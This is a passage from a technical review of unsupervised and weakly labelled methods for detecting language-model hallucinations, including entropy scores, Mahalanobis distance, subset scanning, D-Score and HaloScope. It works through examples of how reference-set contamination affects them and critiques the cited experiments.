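where m is the number of tokens in the answer, μ₀ is the mean entropy of faithful tokens, μ is the mean entropy that corresponds to the threshold, and d is the size of the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a gap μ − μ₀ of 0.5 and an answer of ten tokens, the bound is 0.95. It guarantees only that the detector flags no more than 95% of faithful answers. Bringing the bound down to 5% takes about 645 tokens, or 54 if the entropies use only the 20 most probable tokens. In the datasets that Villani and colleagues used, the median answer had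 4 to 15 tokens.

As predicted, both error rates fell exponentially with length on artificial answers made by drawing tokens independently from pools of faithful and hallucinated tokens. The rates were 30% to 40% at about ten tokens and below 0.1% at 1,000. Because this procedure builds in the independence assumption, it checks the mathematics but not how CES behaves on real long texts.

### How far contamination can move F

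Let γ be the share of tokens in the reference pool that come from hallucinated answers, and let F₁ be the distribution of those tokens' entropies. The pool then follows a mixture:

F_γ(z) = (1 − γ)F₀(z) + γF₁(z)

Subtracting F₀(z) from both sides gives

F_γ(z) − F₀(z) = γ(F₁(z) − F₀(z))

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between two distributions is the largest absolute gap between their distribution functions. Contamination therefore changes F at any point by at most γ times the distance between the faithful and hallucinated distributions. In the worked example, if γ = 0.3, F₁(0.5) = 0.60 and F₁(1.5) = 0.85, then F drops by 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03 at both points.

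Villani and colleagues use a looser bound, γ plus the estimation error ε, without scaling γ by the distance. At γ = 0.5 and the median distance in their experiments, 0.100, the tighter bound limits the movement of F to 0.05, while the looser bound allows 0.5.

γ is the share of tokens, not answers, that are hallucinated. If 27% of answers are hallucinated, and hallucinated answers average 12 tokens while faithful ones average 8, γ is about 0.36.

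A small distance also makes detection harder, because the entropies of faithful and hallucinated tokens overlap heavily. Across the experiments, CES tended to have a higher AUROC where the distance was larger (rank correlation 0.66). Contamination therefore tends to harm F least in the settings where entropy is least useful for detection.

### Eighty experiments with a damaged reference set

Villani and colleagues ran ten models on eight question sets. Six were open-weight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Falcon families, and the other four were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini. The questions covered general knowledge, biomedicine, reading comprehension and arithmetic. Each model gave 500 answers per question set, except on the arithmetic set SVAMP, where it gave 300.

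An LLM judge compared each answer with a reference answer, and any answer it marked incorrect counted as a hallucination, including a wrong sum. GPT-4.1-nano judged the open-weight models and GPT-5.4 judged the GPT models. The median hallucination rate was 27%, and the range was 4% to 78%. At 4%, only 20 of 500 answers are hallucinations, which makes AUROC imprecise.

Villani and colleagues simulated contamination by replacing a growing share of the reference tokens with tokens from hallucinated answers. In a separate experiment, they flipped a random share of the calibration labels, repeating this 30 times for each noise level, and left the test labels unchanged.

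| Reference set for CES | Median AUROC |
|---|---|
| Answers labelled faithful | 0.6531 |
| The same, with 50% of tokens replaced by hallucinated ones | 0.6533 |
| Answers labelled faithful after 50% of labels were flipped | 0.6530 |
| All answers, without labels | 0.6531 |

Flipping half the labels is a milder test than it sounds, because the answers labelled faithful are then a random half of all the answers and contain hallucinations at the overall rate. In these experiments, about 64 of the roughly 250 answers in the reference set were hallucinated.

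Both tests also placed the errors at random, but a real judge makes more mistakes on some kinds of answer than on others. If it mainly misses confident hallucinations, F hardly changes, because their low entropies resemble those of faithful tokens. If it rejects correct answers with unusual wording, F loses high-entropy faithful tokens, and scores rise instead of falling.

The same answers were used to build F and to test the score. This overlap probably inflates AUROC very little, because removing a ten-token answer from a pool of 5,000 tokens moves F by at most about 0.002. But the design can't show how CES performs on questions unlike those in the reference set, or how well a threshold works on new answers.

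### Comparison with perplexity and 15 other methods

The median AUROC of unsupervised CES was 0.653, against 0.652 for perplexity. Villani and colleagues report a median gain of about 0.007 when the two are compared within each experiment. Subtracting their rounded AUROC values gives a similar figure, about 0.005, with CES higher in 54 experiments, equal in 5 and lower in 21. The gain is most consistent on DROP, a set of questions that require counting or arithmetic over a passage, where CES never scores below perplexity. The average gain is larger for the open-weight models (0.008) than for the GPT models (0.003).

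The gain is statistically significant in the paper's test, but that test treats the 80 experiments as independent, although several models answered the same questions. The formula was also chosen partly from patterns in the data. CES had the best average rank among 44 ways of combining entropy statistics, but that comparison used the same 80 experiments. Some of this small gain could therefore come from how the formula was chosen.

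The baseline is also in doubt. Villani and colleagues tested mean token entropy, which they call length-normalised entropy, and its AUROC values match those of perplexity to three decimals in all 80 experiments. Two different scores would almost never match this closely, so both sets of values may come from the same calculation.

CES won 854 of 1,279 pairwise comparisons with the 16 other methods. Several of those methods are closely related, including three versions of kernel language entropy and the supervised version of CES, so some wins count almost the same result more than once. CES had an average rank of 6.29 out of 17, just behind a version of kernel language entropy, which had the best average rank at 6.16.

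Villani and colleagues used a ranking test that cannot separate methods whose average ranks differ by less than 2.78. They therefore place CES in a top group with methods that need ten extra answers per question. The group also includes perplexity, which has an average rank of 8.20.

Other methods beat CES in some settings. Embedding regression, which uses numerical representations of repeated answers, came first in 32 experiments, while CES came first in 9. Self-evaluation beat CES in 21 of 32 experiments with GPT models but in only 4 of 48 with open-weight models. With GPT-4o-mini on biomedical questions, self-evaluation had an AUROC of 0.850, against 0.698 for CES.

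CES had a median AUROC of 0.669 on the GPT models and 0.642 on the open-weight models. This difference is hard to interpret because the two groups had different judges and question samples. They also differed in decoding, since the GPT models sampled at temperature 0.7 while the open-weight models always chose the most probable token. In a separate study, Agnimo and colleagues found that the comparison of uncertainty scores was stable when they changed the judge, which suggests that rankings of methods depend less on the judge than AUROC values do.

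### Why the ranking barely changes

F never decreases as entropy rises, so if one answer has both a higher mean entropy and a higher maximum entropy than another, both factors in its score are at least as high, whatever reference set produced F. Contamination of the reference set can therefore reverse the order of two answers only when one has the higher mean and the other has the higher maximum. Since AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, contamination can change how any other pair affects it only by creating or breaking a tie.

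The table adds a second invented answer to the earlier example.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Maximum entropy | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Clean F at the mean and maximum | 0.70 and 0.95 | 0.74 and 0.89 |
| CES with clean F | 0.815 | 0.812 |
| Contaminated F at the mean and maximum | 0.67 and 0.92 | 0.72 and 0.87 |
| CES with contaminated F | 0.785 | 0.791 |

The order changes only because the two scores were almost equal. If CES used the mean alone, even a reference set made entirely of hallucinations would not change the order, as long as F kept rising over the relevant range.

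Replacing F with a straight line would make the score a constant times √(h̄ × h_max), which would rank answers without a reference set. Comparing CES with this formula would show how much the reference data contribute to the ranking. Clean labels evidently contribute almost nothing, since the unsupervised version of CES did as well as the supervised one.

The balance between mean and maximum token entropy can matter more than the reference set. Qiao and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, and labelled the answers with two automatic rules. Mean token entropy had an AUROC of 0.35 under one rule and 0.44 under the other, while the lowest token probability had 0.75 or 0.77. Villani and colleagues report 0.63 for mean entropy with the chat version of the same model on SQuAD. A formula that always weights the mean and maximum equally may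 therefore work in one setup but not another.

Scores can shift even when their order stays the same. With a threshold of 0.80, a system flags answer A when F is clean but not when F is contaminated. Because hallucinated tokens tend to have higher entropies, contamination lowers most scores. At a fixed threshold, this leads to fewer false alarms but more missed hallucinations. Villani and colleagues conclude that developers can use CES with noisy labels without losing performance. Their AUROC results support this conclusion for ranking, but not for detection at a fixed threshold.

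### Answer length and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

CES lies between 0 and 1, but it is not the probability of a hallucination. A score of 0.82 also does not mean that an answer is more uncertain than 82% of faithful answers, because F describes single tokens. The highest entropy in an answer usually ranks high in the pool even when the answer is faithful. If m token entropies are independent draws from F, F(h_max) is m/(m + 1) on average, which is 0.80 for 4 tokens and 0.94 for 15.

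With F(h̄) = 0.70, these values give scores of about 0.75 and 0.81. A threshold of 0.80 would separate the two answers purely because their lengths differ. Villani and colleagues describe CES as comparable across models and tasks without a new threshold, but this length effect makes their claim doubtful when answers differ in length.

Among other detectors, better ranking can come with worse calibration. In *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, the method with the smallest average gap between predicted probabilities and observed hallucination rates (0.083) had an AUROC of only 0.527. Another method had a higher AUROC, 0.638, but a gap of 0.372.

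Length can also affect the ranking, since a longer answer is more likely to contain a high-entropy token. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), hallucinated answers were consistently longer than faithful ones, and simple length statistics often matched or beat more complex detectors. In Villani and colleagues' experiments, however, length alone had a median AUROC of 0.562, so it is unlikely to explain most of CES's performance. Agnimo and colleagues found no recurring dependence on length in the uncertainty scores they tested on RAGTruth.

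To separate length from correctness, *The First Token Knows* (2026) correlated a confidence score from the first token with answer length, then removed the effect of correctness from both. On the question set PopQA, correlations of −0.13 to −0.16 shrank to between −0.02 and −0.04. On TriviaQA, correlations of −0.17 and −0.18 remained for two of three models. The same calculation for h_max would show how much of its contribution comes from length.

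Short answers are a particular problem for the one-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares all the entropies in an answer with F and uses the largest gap as the score. In the contamination experiment, its median AUROC was below chance, at 0.431 with a clean reference set and 0.421 at 50% contamination. Villani and colleagues report 0.555 for the supervised test in their main results and do not explain the difference.

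Two properties of the test could push it below 0.5. First, the test gives high scores to answers with unusually low entropies as well as unusually high ones. Second, the gap tends to be larger in short answers by chance. When all tokens come from F, the gap averages about 0.40 for 4 tokens and 0.22 for 15, so longer hallucinated answers can score lower than shorter faithful ones.

The test works better on thousands of tokens at once. Villani and colleagues pooled all the tokens in each experiment and found a significant difference between faithful and hallucinated entropies in 72 of 80 cases. When they subtracted the means, the difference was significant in all 80, which they take as evidence that the distribution's shape carries information beyond the mean.

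However, subtracting the mean can create part of that difference. Suppose that 40% of tokens in both groups have an entropy of 0, and the group means are 0.3 and 0.4. After subtraction, these tokens have values of −0.3 in one group and −0.4 in the other, so the distance is at least 0.40. The small gain of CES over perplexity is a better measure of what the maximum adds to detection.

### Confident errors and missing probabilities

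If wrong and right answers have the same entropy distribution, F₁ equals F₀, and no reference set can separate them. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, measured how often token uncertainty fails in a related way. They drew repeated answers to questions from seven datasets and looked at cases where all the answers to a question had the same meaning. Their uncertainty score combines mean entropy with the variation in confidence across answers. Depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of the hallucinated cases had a lower score than the median faithful case.

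CES also requires the probabilities of tokens other than the chosen one. For the GPT models, Villani and colleagues used an interface that returned the 20 most probable tokens at each step. When Pawar and colleagues requested five from GPT-5.4, they received only one. With a single token, the rescaled probability is always 1 and the entropy is always 0, so CES would give every answer the same score.

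## Outlier detection over hidden states

CES uses only entropies, so it cannot separate a wrong answer from a right one when their entropies are the same. Their hidden states may still differ, because hidden states contain some information that does not affect the next-token distribution. One-class detectors use hidden states much as CES uses entropies. They model where the hidden states of a reference set usually lie, and give high scores to new answers whose hidden states lie far from there.

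Outlier detection assumes that the reference set is clean and that hallucinations are outliers. Robust statistics can partly compensate for a contaminated reference set, but they cannot help if hallucinations occupy the same region of the hidden-state space as faithful answers.

The approach comes from out-of-distribution detection, which looks for inputs unlike those a classifier was trained on. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) names two obstacles to applying it to language models. Estimating the necessary statistics from a language model's training data is impractical, and the random choice of tokens adds variance to the scores. Using a reference set of answers to one kind of question avoids the first obstacle, but the detector then treats other kinds of question as unusual too.

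### Mahalanobis distance

An answer has a hidden state for every token, so the developer first needs to reduce it to one vector. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), a software library of uncertainty scores, suggests averaging the last layer's hidden states over the generated tokens. If h is this average for a new answer, μ is the mean over the reference set and Σ is the reference set's covariance matrix, the Mahalanobis distance is

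D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

The covariance matrix records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Multiplying by its inverse expresses distance in units of the usual spread in each direction.

Suppose hidden states had only two coordinates, and those of faithful answers were centred on (0, 0), with a variance of 4 horizontally and 1 vertically and no correlation. A faithful answer A at (4, 0) and a hallucinated answer B at (0, 5) have similar Euclidean distances from the centre, 4 and 5. But A is two standard deviations from the centre and B is five, so their Mahalanobis distances are 2 and 5.

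The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a second distance, measured from a large collection of general text, to lower the score of answers that would be unusual anywhere. Suppose the general text has the same centre, with standard deviations of 4 horizontally and 5 vertically, and a third answer, C, is faithful but lies at (12, 0). Before subtraction, C has a distance of 6 and B has a distance of 5. After subtraction, C scores 6 − 3 = 3 and B scores 5 − 1 = 4, so B, the hallucination, now ranks higher.

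That result depends on taking the square root when calculating the distance. Agnimo and colleagues include the root and *LM-Polygraph* omits it, so two scores with the same name can rank the same answers differently. Omitting the root doesn't change the ranking by plain distance, but it can change the ranking by relative distance. Without it, C scores 36 − 9 = 27 and B scores 25 − 1 = 24.

For real hidden states with 4,096 coordinates, the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and 1,000 reference answers are too few to make it invertible. Developers therefore have to stabilise the matrix artificially or reduce the number of coordinates first.

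### How hallucinations in the reference set hide others

Suppose a share γ of the reference set consists of hallucinations centred on B's position, (0, 5), with the same spread as the faithful answers. The vertical mean then rises from 0 to 5γ, and the vertical variance rises from 1 to 1 + 25γ(1 − γ).

| Share of hallucinations | Mean | Vertical variance | Distance of A (faithful) | Distance of B (hallucination) |
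|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | (0, 0) | 1 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| 10% | (0, 0.5) | 3.25 | 2.02 | 2.50 |
| 20% | (0, 1) | 5 | 2.05 | 1.79 |

At 10% contamination, hallucination B still scores higher than the faithful answer, but its score no longer exceeds the threshold of 3. At 20%, the faithful answer scores higher. This effect, called masking, occurs because the contamination moves the reference mean towards B and increases the variance, so B's remaining distance from the mean gives a lower score.

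However far away a cluster of hallucinations lies, the measured distance of its centre stays below √((1 − γ)/γ), which is 3 when the hallucinations' share γ is 10% and 2 when it is 20%. Hallucinations scattered in many directions would cause less of a problem, since each would add little to the variance in any one direction.

Contamination affects CES much less than a Mahalanobis distance, because it leaves most pairs of answers in the same order. The Mahalanobis distance takes its centre and the scale of every direction from the reference set, so contamination can distort both.

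### What a robust estimate recovers

Robust density estimation is meant to ignore the contaminated part of the reference set. It first reduces the hidden states to fewer coordinates, then applies the minimum covariance determinant, a method from 1984 that searches for the subset of a chosen size, at least half of the data, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. In two dimensions, this is roughly the subset covering the smallest area. The mean and covariance are computed from this subset alone, with a correction for leaving out the outermost points.

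In the example with 20% contamination, the determinant is 4 × 5 = 20 for the whole reference set and 4 × 1 = 4 for the faithful answers. If the method keeps 75 of 100 answers, it can leave out all 20 hallucinations, and subsets without them are generally the most compact. The estimates are then close to the clean values, so A returns to about 2 and B to about 5.

The recovery fails if there are more hallucinations than the method can leave out. It can also fail if the hallucinations form the tighter group, because the calculation does not test whether the tighter group is the faithful one.

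Reducing the number of coordinates can also hide an outlier. *LM-Polygraph* describes using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions with the most variance. In the clean example, keeping one direction would leave only the horizontal axis, on which B lies exactly at the centre. With 20% contamination in the reference set, the analysis would instead keep the vertical axis, where B stands out.

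All three scores did poorly in the comparison by Agnimo and colleagues, who fitted them to 1,000 training queries per task. This may be weak evidence about how the one-class approach performs with a clean reference set. Across the 12 combinations of model and task, 57% to 96% of the evaluated answers were errors. If the training answers had similar error rates, the reference distribution mainly described hallucinations, and even a robust estimate would have fitted those instead of the faithful answers. Agnimo and colleagues offer another explanation, that hallucinated answers need not have unusual hidden states because they come from the same model as faithful ones.

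Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of a Lie*, tested contamination directly, although with three summary scores instead of hidden states. They asked four vision-language models whether certain objects were in a picture. The scores measured uncertainty in the model's written evidence, uncertainty in its final yes or no, and how much the picture influenced the answer beyond that evidence. They then fitted a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the scores of answers presumed faithful. With a single Gaussian, this method would rank answers exactly as the Mahalanobis distance does.

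Xiong and colleagues presumed that answers were faithful if the final answer was correct, excluding some apparent lucky guesses. They then added hallucinations until these made up 30% of the set. For the model Idefics2, AUROC started at 0.947 and stayed above 0.91. For Llava-v1.6, it started at 0.910 and dropped noticeably, which they attribute to widely scattered hallucinations stretching the fitted distribution. AUROC changed little for Qwen2-VL and DeepSeek-VL2, but it had started at only 0.776 and 0.798 because their hallucinations already overlapped with faithful answers. A detector with a low initial AUROC can therefore look robust to contamination because its score has less room to fall.

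### Subset scanning

A Mahalanobis distance combines all coordinates into one number for each answer. *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* (Rateike, Cintas and colleagues, 2023) instead tests each coordinate, or unit, separately, then searches for a group of statements and units that are anomalous together.

The method starts with a reference set of B true statements. For each unit and each test statement, it computes

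p = (1 + number of reference values at least as high) / (1 + B)

If 19 of 999 reference statements have a value at least as high as the test statement's, p is 20/1,000, or 0.02. When test and reference statements come from the same distribution, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 5% of them fall below 0.05. A group with many more small values than this is suspicious. The Higher Criticism statistic measures the excess:

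score = |N_α − αN| / √(Nα(1 − α))

N is the number of p-values in the group, and N_α is the number below α. If 30 of 200 p-values are below 0.05 and the expected number is 10, the score is 20/√9.5, or about 6.5. Rateike and colleagues compute the score for ten values of α from 0.05 to 0.5 and keep the highest.

The algorithm cannot check every possible group, since 800 statements alone have 2⁸⁰⁰ subsets. Instead, it fixes a set of units and a value of α, then sorts the statements by their share of p-values below α. For that choice, the best group always consists of the top k statements for some k, which leaves only 800 candidates. The algorithm then holds the statements fixed and chooses units in the same way, alternating between the two steps until the score stops rising. This finds a local optimum, which may not be the best group overall.

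False statements can push a unit's value up or down. One version of the method therefore scans for high and low values separately and combines the flagged statements. Another uses two-sided p-values and scans three times, removing the flagged statements between scans.

The test data were simple statements about cities, such as "Surrey is a city in Kenya". Each test set had 800 statements, 80 of them false. The supervised baseline was a classifier trained on 1,739 false statements and about as many true ones, all on other topics. The table gives averages over ten test sets for OPT, a 6.7-billion-parameter model. Precision is the share of flagged statements that were false, and recall is the true positive rate.

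| Layer | Method | Precision | Recall | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Supervised classifier | 0.33 | 0.74 | 23% |
| 20 | Separate high and low scans | 0.45 | 0.61 | 13% |
| 20 | Three two-sided scans | 0.16 | 0.73 | 48% |
| 24 | Supervised classifier | 0.27 | 0.75 | 28% |
| 24 | Separate high and low scans | 0.69 | 0.42 | 8% |
| 24 | Three two-sided scans | 0.15 | 0.69 | 47% |

At layer 20, the separate scans found about 48 of the 80 false statements and wrongly flagged about 59 true ones. The classifier found 59 false statements and wrongly flagged about 121 true ones. Rateike and colleagues call the performance comparable, which is fair for this version. But without AUROC values, it is unclear which method ranks statements better, since the classifier might do as well as the scans with a higher threshold. The precision of 0.69 at layer 24 also had a standard deviation of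 0.27 across test sets. On BERT, an older and smaller model, every method had a precision between 0.07 and 0.13, while random flagging would give 0.10.

The comparison favored the scans because their reference set contained true statements about cities, while the classifier was trained only on other topics. The statements also came from a dataset rather than from the models, so the experiment tests whether a model's hidden states distinguish true from false statements that it reads. This may be easier than detecting its own errors.

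Rateike and colleagues assume that the reference set contains only true statements and leave sets with some false ones to future work. The formula suggests that false statements in the reference set would do limited damage to each p-value. Suppose that 200 of 999 reference statements are false and that, for one unit, all of them have higher values than any true statement. A typical new false statement would then have about 100 reference values above it and a p-value of about 0.10, compared with 0.001 for a clean reference set of the same size. That p-value would still count at an α of 0.15 but not at 0.05. Extreme reference values do no extra harm because the p-value depends only on rank. How well the search would work with many weakened p-values at once is an open question.

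### D-Score, a score without a reference set

*D-Score* (Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of a contaminated reference set by using only the text under test. The method places the tokens' hidden states from one layer side by side in a matrix and computes its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure how strongly the states extend in different directions. The D-Score is the number of singular values that are at least σ₁/τ, where τ is a setting greater than 1. If the values are 100, 40, 25, 12 and 6 and τ is 5, the cut-off is 20 and the score is 3.

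A model reading a false claim may represent both the claim and knowledge that conflicts with it. Raimondi and colleagues prove that the score rises by at least q if this conflict adds q directions, each at right angles to the existing ones and with a singular value that passes the cut-off but does not exceed σ₁. In the example, a new direction with a singular value of 22 would raise the score from 3 to 4. Whether hallucinations add such directions has to be tested empirically.

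On FAVA-Annotation, a dataset of model outputs with human labels, D-Score had an AUROC of 0.63 with Llama 2, 0.67 with Llama 3 and 0.64 with Vicuna, all models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. An earlier hidden-state score had 0.57 to 0.58. On the summaries in RAGTruth, D-Score had 0.57 to 0.62 and the earlier score had 0.52 to 0.55. These results use the best layer for each model. D-Score needs no reference set, but a real application would still need labelled data to choose the layer, τ and the threshold.

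Text length may explain part of D-Score's performance. The score cannot exceed the number of tokens, and the hidden states of longer texts can extend in more directions even when the texts are faithful. Raimondi and colleagues acknowledge this but do not compare D-Score with length alone. On RAGTruth as a whole, Agnimo and colleagues measured a mean AUROC of 0.69 for token count, higher than any D-Score result on summaries. The other baselines also need checking, because perplexity and two entropy scores each have exactly the same AUROC for Llama 2 as for Llama 3 on FAVA-Annotation.

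Raimondi and colleagues also tested the conflict explanation by keeping only hallucinations that the model itself labeled as hallucinations when prompted. AUROC rose to 0.73 for Llama 3, consistent with the explanation, but only to 0.65 for Vicuna, and it did not rise for Llama 2. The Llama 3 subset had just 118 samples.

### Are hallucinations outliers?

Some apparent evidence that hallucinations are outliers relies on labels. *Hallucination as an Anomaly* (2026) describes a model in which factual hidden states lie in dense regions and hallucinated ones in sparse regions. But its training uses labeled examples of both kinds and explicitly pushes the hallucinated ones into the sparse regions. The resulting separation does not show that hallucinations would be outliers to a detector trained only on faithful outputs.

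In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that whether a model knows what it doesn't know depends on how the hallucination arises. They call a hallucination "associated" when it relies on an association that the model can also use to give correct answers. For example, Barack Obama's name often appears with "Chicago" in training texts, and a model relying on that association can wrongly say he was born there. If the model knows nothing about a person called Brenda Johnston and gives "Portland" as her birthplace, the hallucination is "unassociated".

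To distinguish associated from unassociated hallucinations, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much the next-token distribution changed. A wrong answer counted as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Of 12,293 completions by Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, 3,506 were correct, 1,406 were associated hallucinations and 7,381 were unassociated hallucinations.

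Cheang and colleagues then trained probes on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 hallucinations of one kind, and tested them on 200 of each. They also tested two simple scores, the probability of the answer and the popularity of the subject on Wikipedia. The table gives AUROC.

| Signal | Llama 3, associated | Llama 3, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
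| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Subject popularity | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

A detector trained only on faithful examples is unlikely to do better on associated hallucinations than the probes, because the probes were trained on labelled examples of those errors. Associated hallucinations are also more common on subjects people are likely to ask about. They made up 14% of completions about the most popular subjects and 1% of those about the least popular.

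The sorting method exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because it labels wrong answers "associated" when they depend on the subject as correct answers do. However, Cheang and colleagues also found that disturbing the hidden states affected correct answers and associated hallucinations similarly, which the sorting did not guarantee. The results cover short factual completions by two models. An AUROC of 0.69 still indicates some difference between the groups.

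Even the unassociated hallucinations may be hard for a one-class detector to identify. At layer 25 of Llama 3, their hidden states had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 with one another, compared with about 0.2 for correct answers, so the hallucinations formed the tighter group. A probe can learn to recognise a tight group anywhere, but a Mahalanobis distance gives it high scores only if it lies far outside the wide spread of correct answers. On an unchecked log with these proportions, a robust estimate might even fit the unassociated hallucinations instead of the faithful outputs, since the hallucinations are both the majority and more alike. HaloScope separates unlabelled outputs along directions in the hidden states, so it needs no faithful reference set, but it still requires a way to determine which side contains the hallucinations.

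### A theorem about learning from true statements alone

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether a detector can learn to identify hallucination from true statements alone. Their mathematical model starts with a known list of possible "languages", each a set of statements that might be exactly the true ones. One of them, K, is correct, but the detector does not know which. It receives the statements in K one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and every statement eventually appears. It can also check whether any given statement is in G, the set of statements the language model can produce. The language model hallucinates if G contains anything outside K.

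After each new statement, the detector guesses whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its guesses are right. Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can succeed exactly when a learner could eventually identify K from the same true statements. Work on language learning since the 1960s has shown that few lists of languages allow such identification.

A small case shows why. Suppose the statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and either all of them are true or only the first n are, for some unknown n. The model can produce every statement, so it hallucinates unless all are true. An adversary shows the detector statement 1 repeatedly. That may be the only true statement, so a successful detector must eventually guess "hallucinates". The adversary then repeats statement 2 until the detector makes the same guess, moves on to statement 3, and so on. Every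 statement eventually appears, so all are true and the model never hallucinated, yet the detector is wrong infinitely often.

Karbasi and colleagues give a different example, in which language i contains all multiples of i, and state that detection is impossible there. This is a mistake, because the smallest number shown so far eventually equals i, which identifies the language. The theorem does not depend on this example.

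Labelled false statements make detection possible for every list of languages. If the detector receives every possible statement with a correct label, it only has to check whether the model can produce any of those labelled false. It will eventually find one if and only if the model hallucinates. However, every statement must eventually be labelled, and there is no bound on how many labelled statements the detector needs before its guesses are right.

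In the model, every statement is clearly true or false, the training data contain no errors, the detector has unlimited computing power, and there are no prompts. Karbasi and colleagues argue that most of these simplifications make the task easier, so the impossibility should also hold in practice. They also expect it to hold when statements arrive at random instead of in an order chosen by an adversary.

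But the theorem is about deciding whether a model can ever produce a false statement, and a single one among billions is enough for a "yes". Detectors such as the Mahalanobis distance instead estimate which answers are likely to be false, and the theorem sets no limit on their AUROC. A detector trained only on faithful answers could rank 90% of pairs correctly without contradicting the theorem. The detector in the theorem also has no access to hidden states or probabilities, and it must succeed for every language on the list, including ones that would never occur in practice.

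The positive result is just as impractical, because it requires correct labels. If even one true statement that the model can produce is labeled "false", the detector in the proof will report hallucinations forever. Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether detection is possible with noisy labels, and whether a detector could at least identify when the share of hallucinations exceeds a given level.

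## Learning from unlabelled model outputs

One-class detectors can use an unchecked log of a chatbot's outputs as a reference set, but they rely on few of those outputs being hallucinations. Other methods treat the log as a mixture, in which an unknown share π of the outputs are hallucinations, and try to separate these from the rest.

These methods differ in how they decide which group of outputs contains the hallucinations. HaloScope assumes that hallucinations are the minority and lie further from the average. Contrast-Consistent Search uses the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but this does not identify which group is hallucinated. The Truthfulness Separator Vector uses a few dozen labels.

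### HaloScope step by step

HaloScope needs one answer from the model to each of N questions. Du and colleagues then proceed as follows:

1. They feed each question and its answer back into the model and take the hidden state of the last token at one layer. Subtracting the average of all N vectors from each one leaves the centred vectors f₁ to f_N.
2. Singular value decomposition finds the directions v₁, v₂ and so on, at right angles to one another, along which the centred vectors extend furthest. The singular value σ_j measures how far they extend along v_j.
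3. Each output gets a membership score, ζ_i = (1/k) Σ_j σ_j ⟨f_i, v_j⟩², where the sum runs over the top k directions and ⟨f_i, v_j⟩ is the position of output i along v_j.
4. Outputs with a score above a cutoff T form a "hallucinated" group, and the rest form a "truthful" group.
5. A small neural network with 1,024 hidden units learns to tell the two groups apart. This classifier then scores new answers, with no need for repeated sampling.

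For two directions with singular values of 30 and 10, an output at positions 2 and −3 along them has a membership score of (30 × 4 + 10 × 9)/2 = 105. Squaring removes the sign, so an output at −2 and 3 has the same score.

Du and colleagues argue in their slides that faithful outputs lie close to the average because they are the majority. The first direction should then point towards the hallucinations, since that is where the variance is greatest.

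The table gives AUROC for answers by the 7-billion-parameter chat version of LLaMA-2. The labels come from automatic comparison with reference answers. TyDiQA-GP is a reading comprehension dataset.

| Method | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | CoQA | TyDiQA-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.568 | 0.721 | 0.695 | 0.785 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.622 | 0.732 | 0.632 | 0.739 |
| Contrast-Consistent Search, on model outputs | 0.680 | 0.636 | 0.513 | 0.804 |
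| HaloScope | 0.786 | 0.774 | 0.764 | 0.940 |

A classifier trained on true labels for the same outputs reached an AUROC of 0.810 on TruthfulQA, only 0.024 above HaloScope's 0.786. But the test set had about 204 answers, so an AUROC near 0.79 has a standard error of about 0.03. HaloScope scored 0.764 with another random split, 0.755 with 500 unlabelled outputs instead of 512, and 0.761 with 200. Its lead over perplexity is 0.22 on TruthfulQA, which is far too large to be noise of this kind, and 0.05 on TriviaQA. In a later benchmark with newer models, Li and colleagues measured AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.70 for HaloScope, depending on the model and the type of task.

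The membership score contributes something that other scores do not. When Du and colleagues used other scores to form the two groups and trained the same kind of classifier, AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.660 with semantic entropy and 0.574 with SelfCheckGPT.

### What 100 labelled questions contribute

Du and colleagues say HaloScope needs no manual annotation, but they used 100 validation questions with reference answers to choose the layer, the number of directions k and the cutoff T. This model has 32 layers, so trying k from 1 to 10 at each layer gives 320 combinations even with T fixed. An AUROC measured on 100 answers has a standard error of about 0.05, so the best of several hundred combinations scores highest partly by chance.

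HaloScope's performance depends heavily on the choice of layer. Summing the scores from all layers, which avoids this choice, lowered AUROC on TruthfulQA to 0.658. HaloScope also assumes that hallucinations lie farther from the average than faithful outputs do, and the validation labels can hide a failure of this assumption. At a layer where hallucinations lie closer, HaloScope ranks answers backwards, but the developer sees a low validation AUROC and moves on to another layer. The published results are therefore for a method that uses 100 labels.

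Du and colleagues also had to choose where within a layer to read the vector. For the OPT model with 6.7 billion parameters, the feedforward output gave 0.732 on TruthfulQA and the layer's final output gave 0.690. The 0.732 is also the main test result, so the test data probably influenced this choice.

### When the split can work

Let μ_true and μ_hal be the average hidden states of faithful and hallucinated outputs, and let Δ = μ_hal − μ_true be the shift between them. The average over the whole log is μ = (1 − π)μ_true + πμ_hal. Subtracting it from each class average gives

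μ_true − μ = −πΔ

μ_hal − μ = (1 − π)Δ

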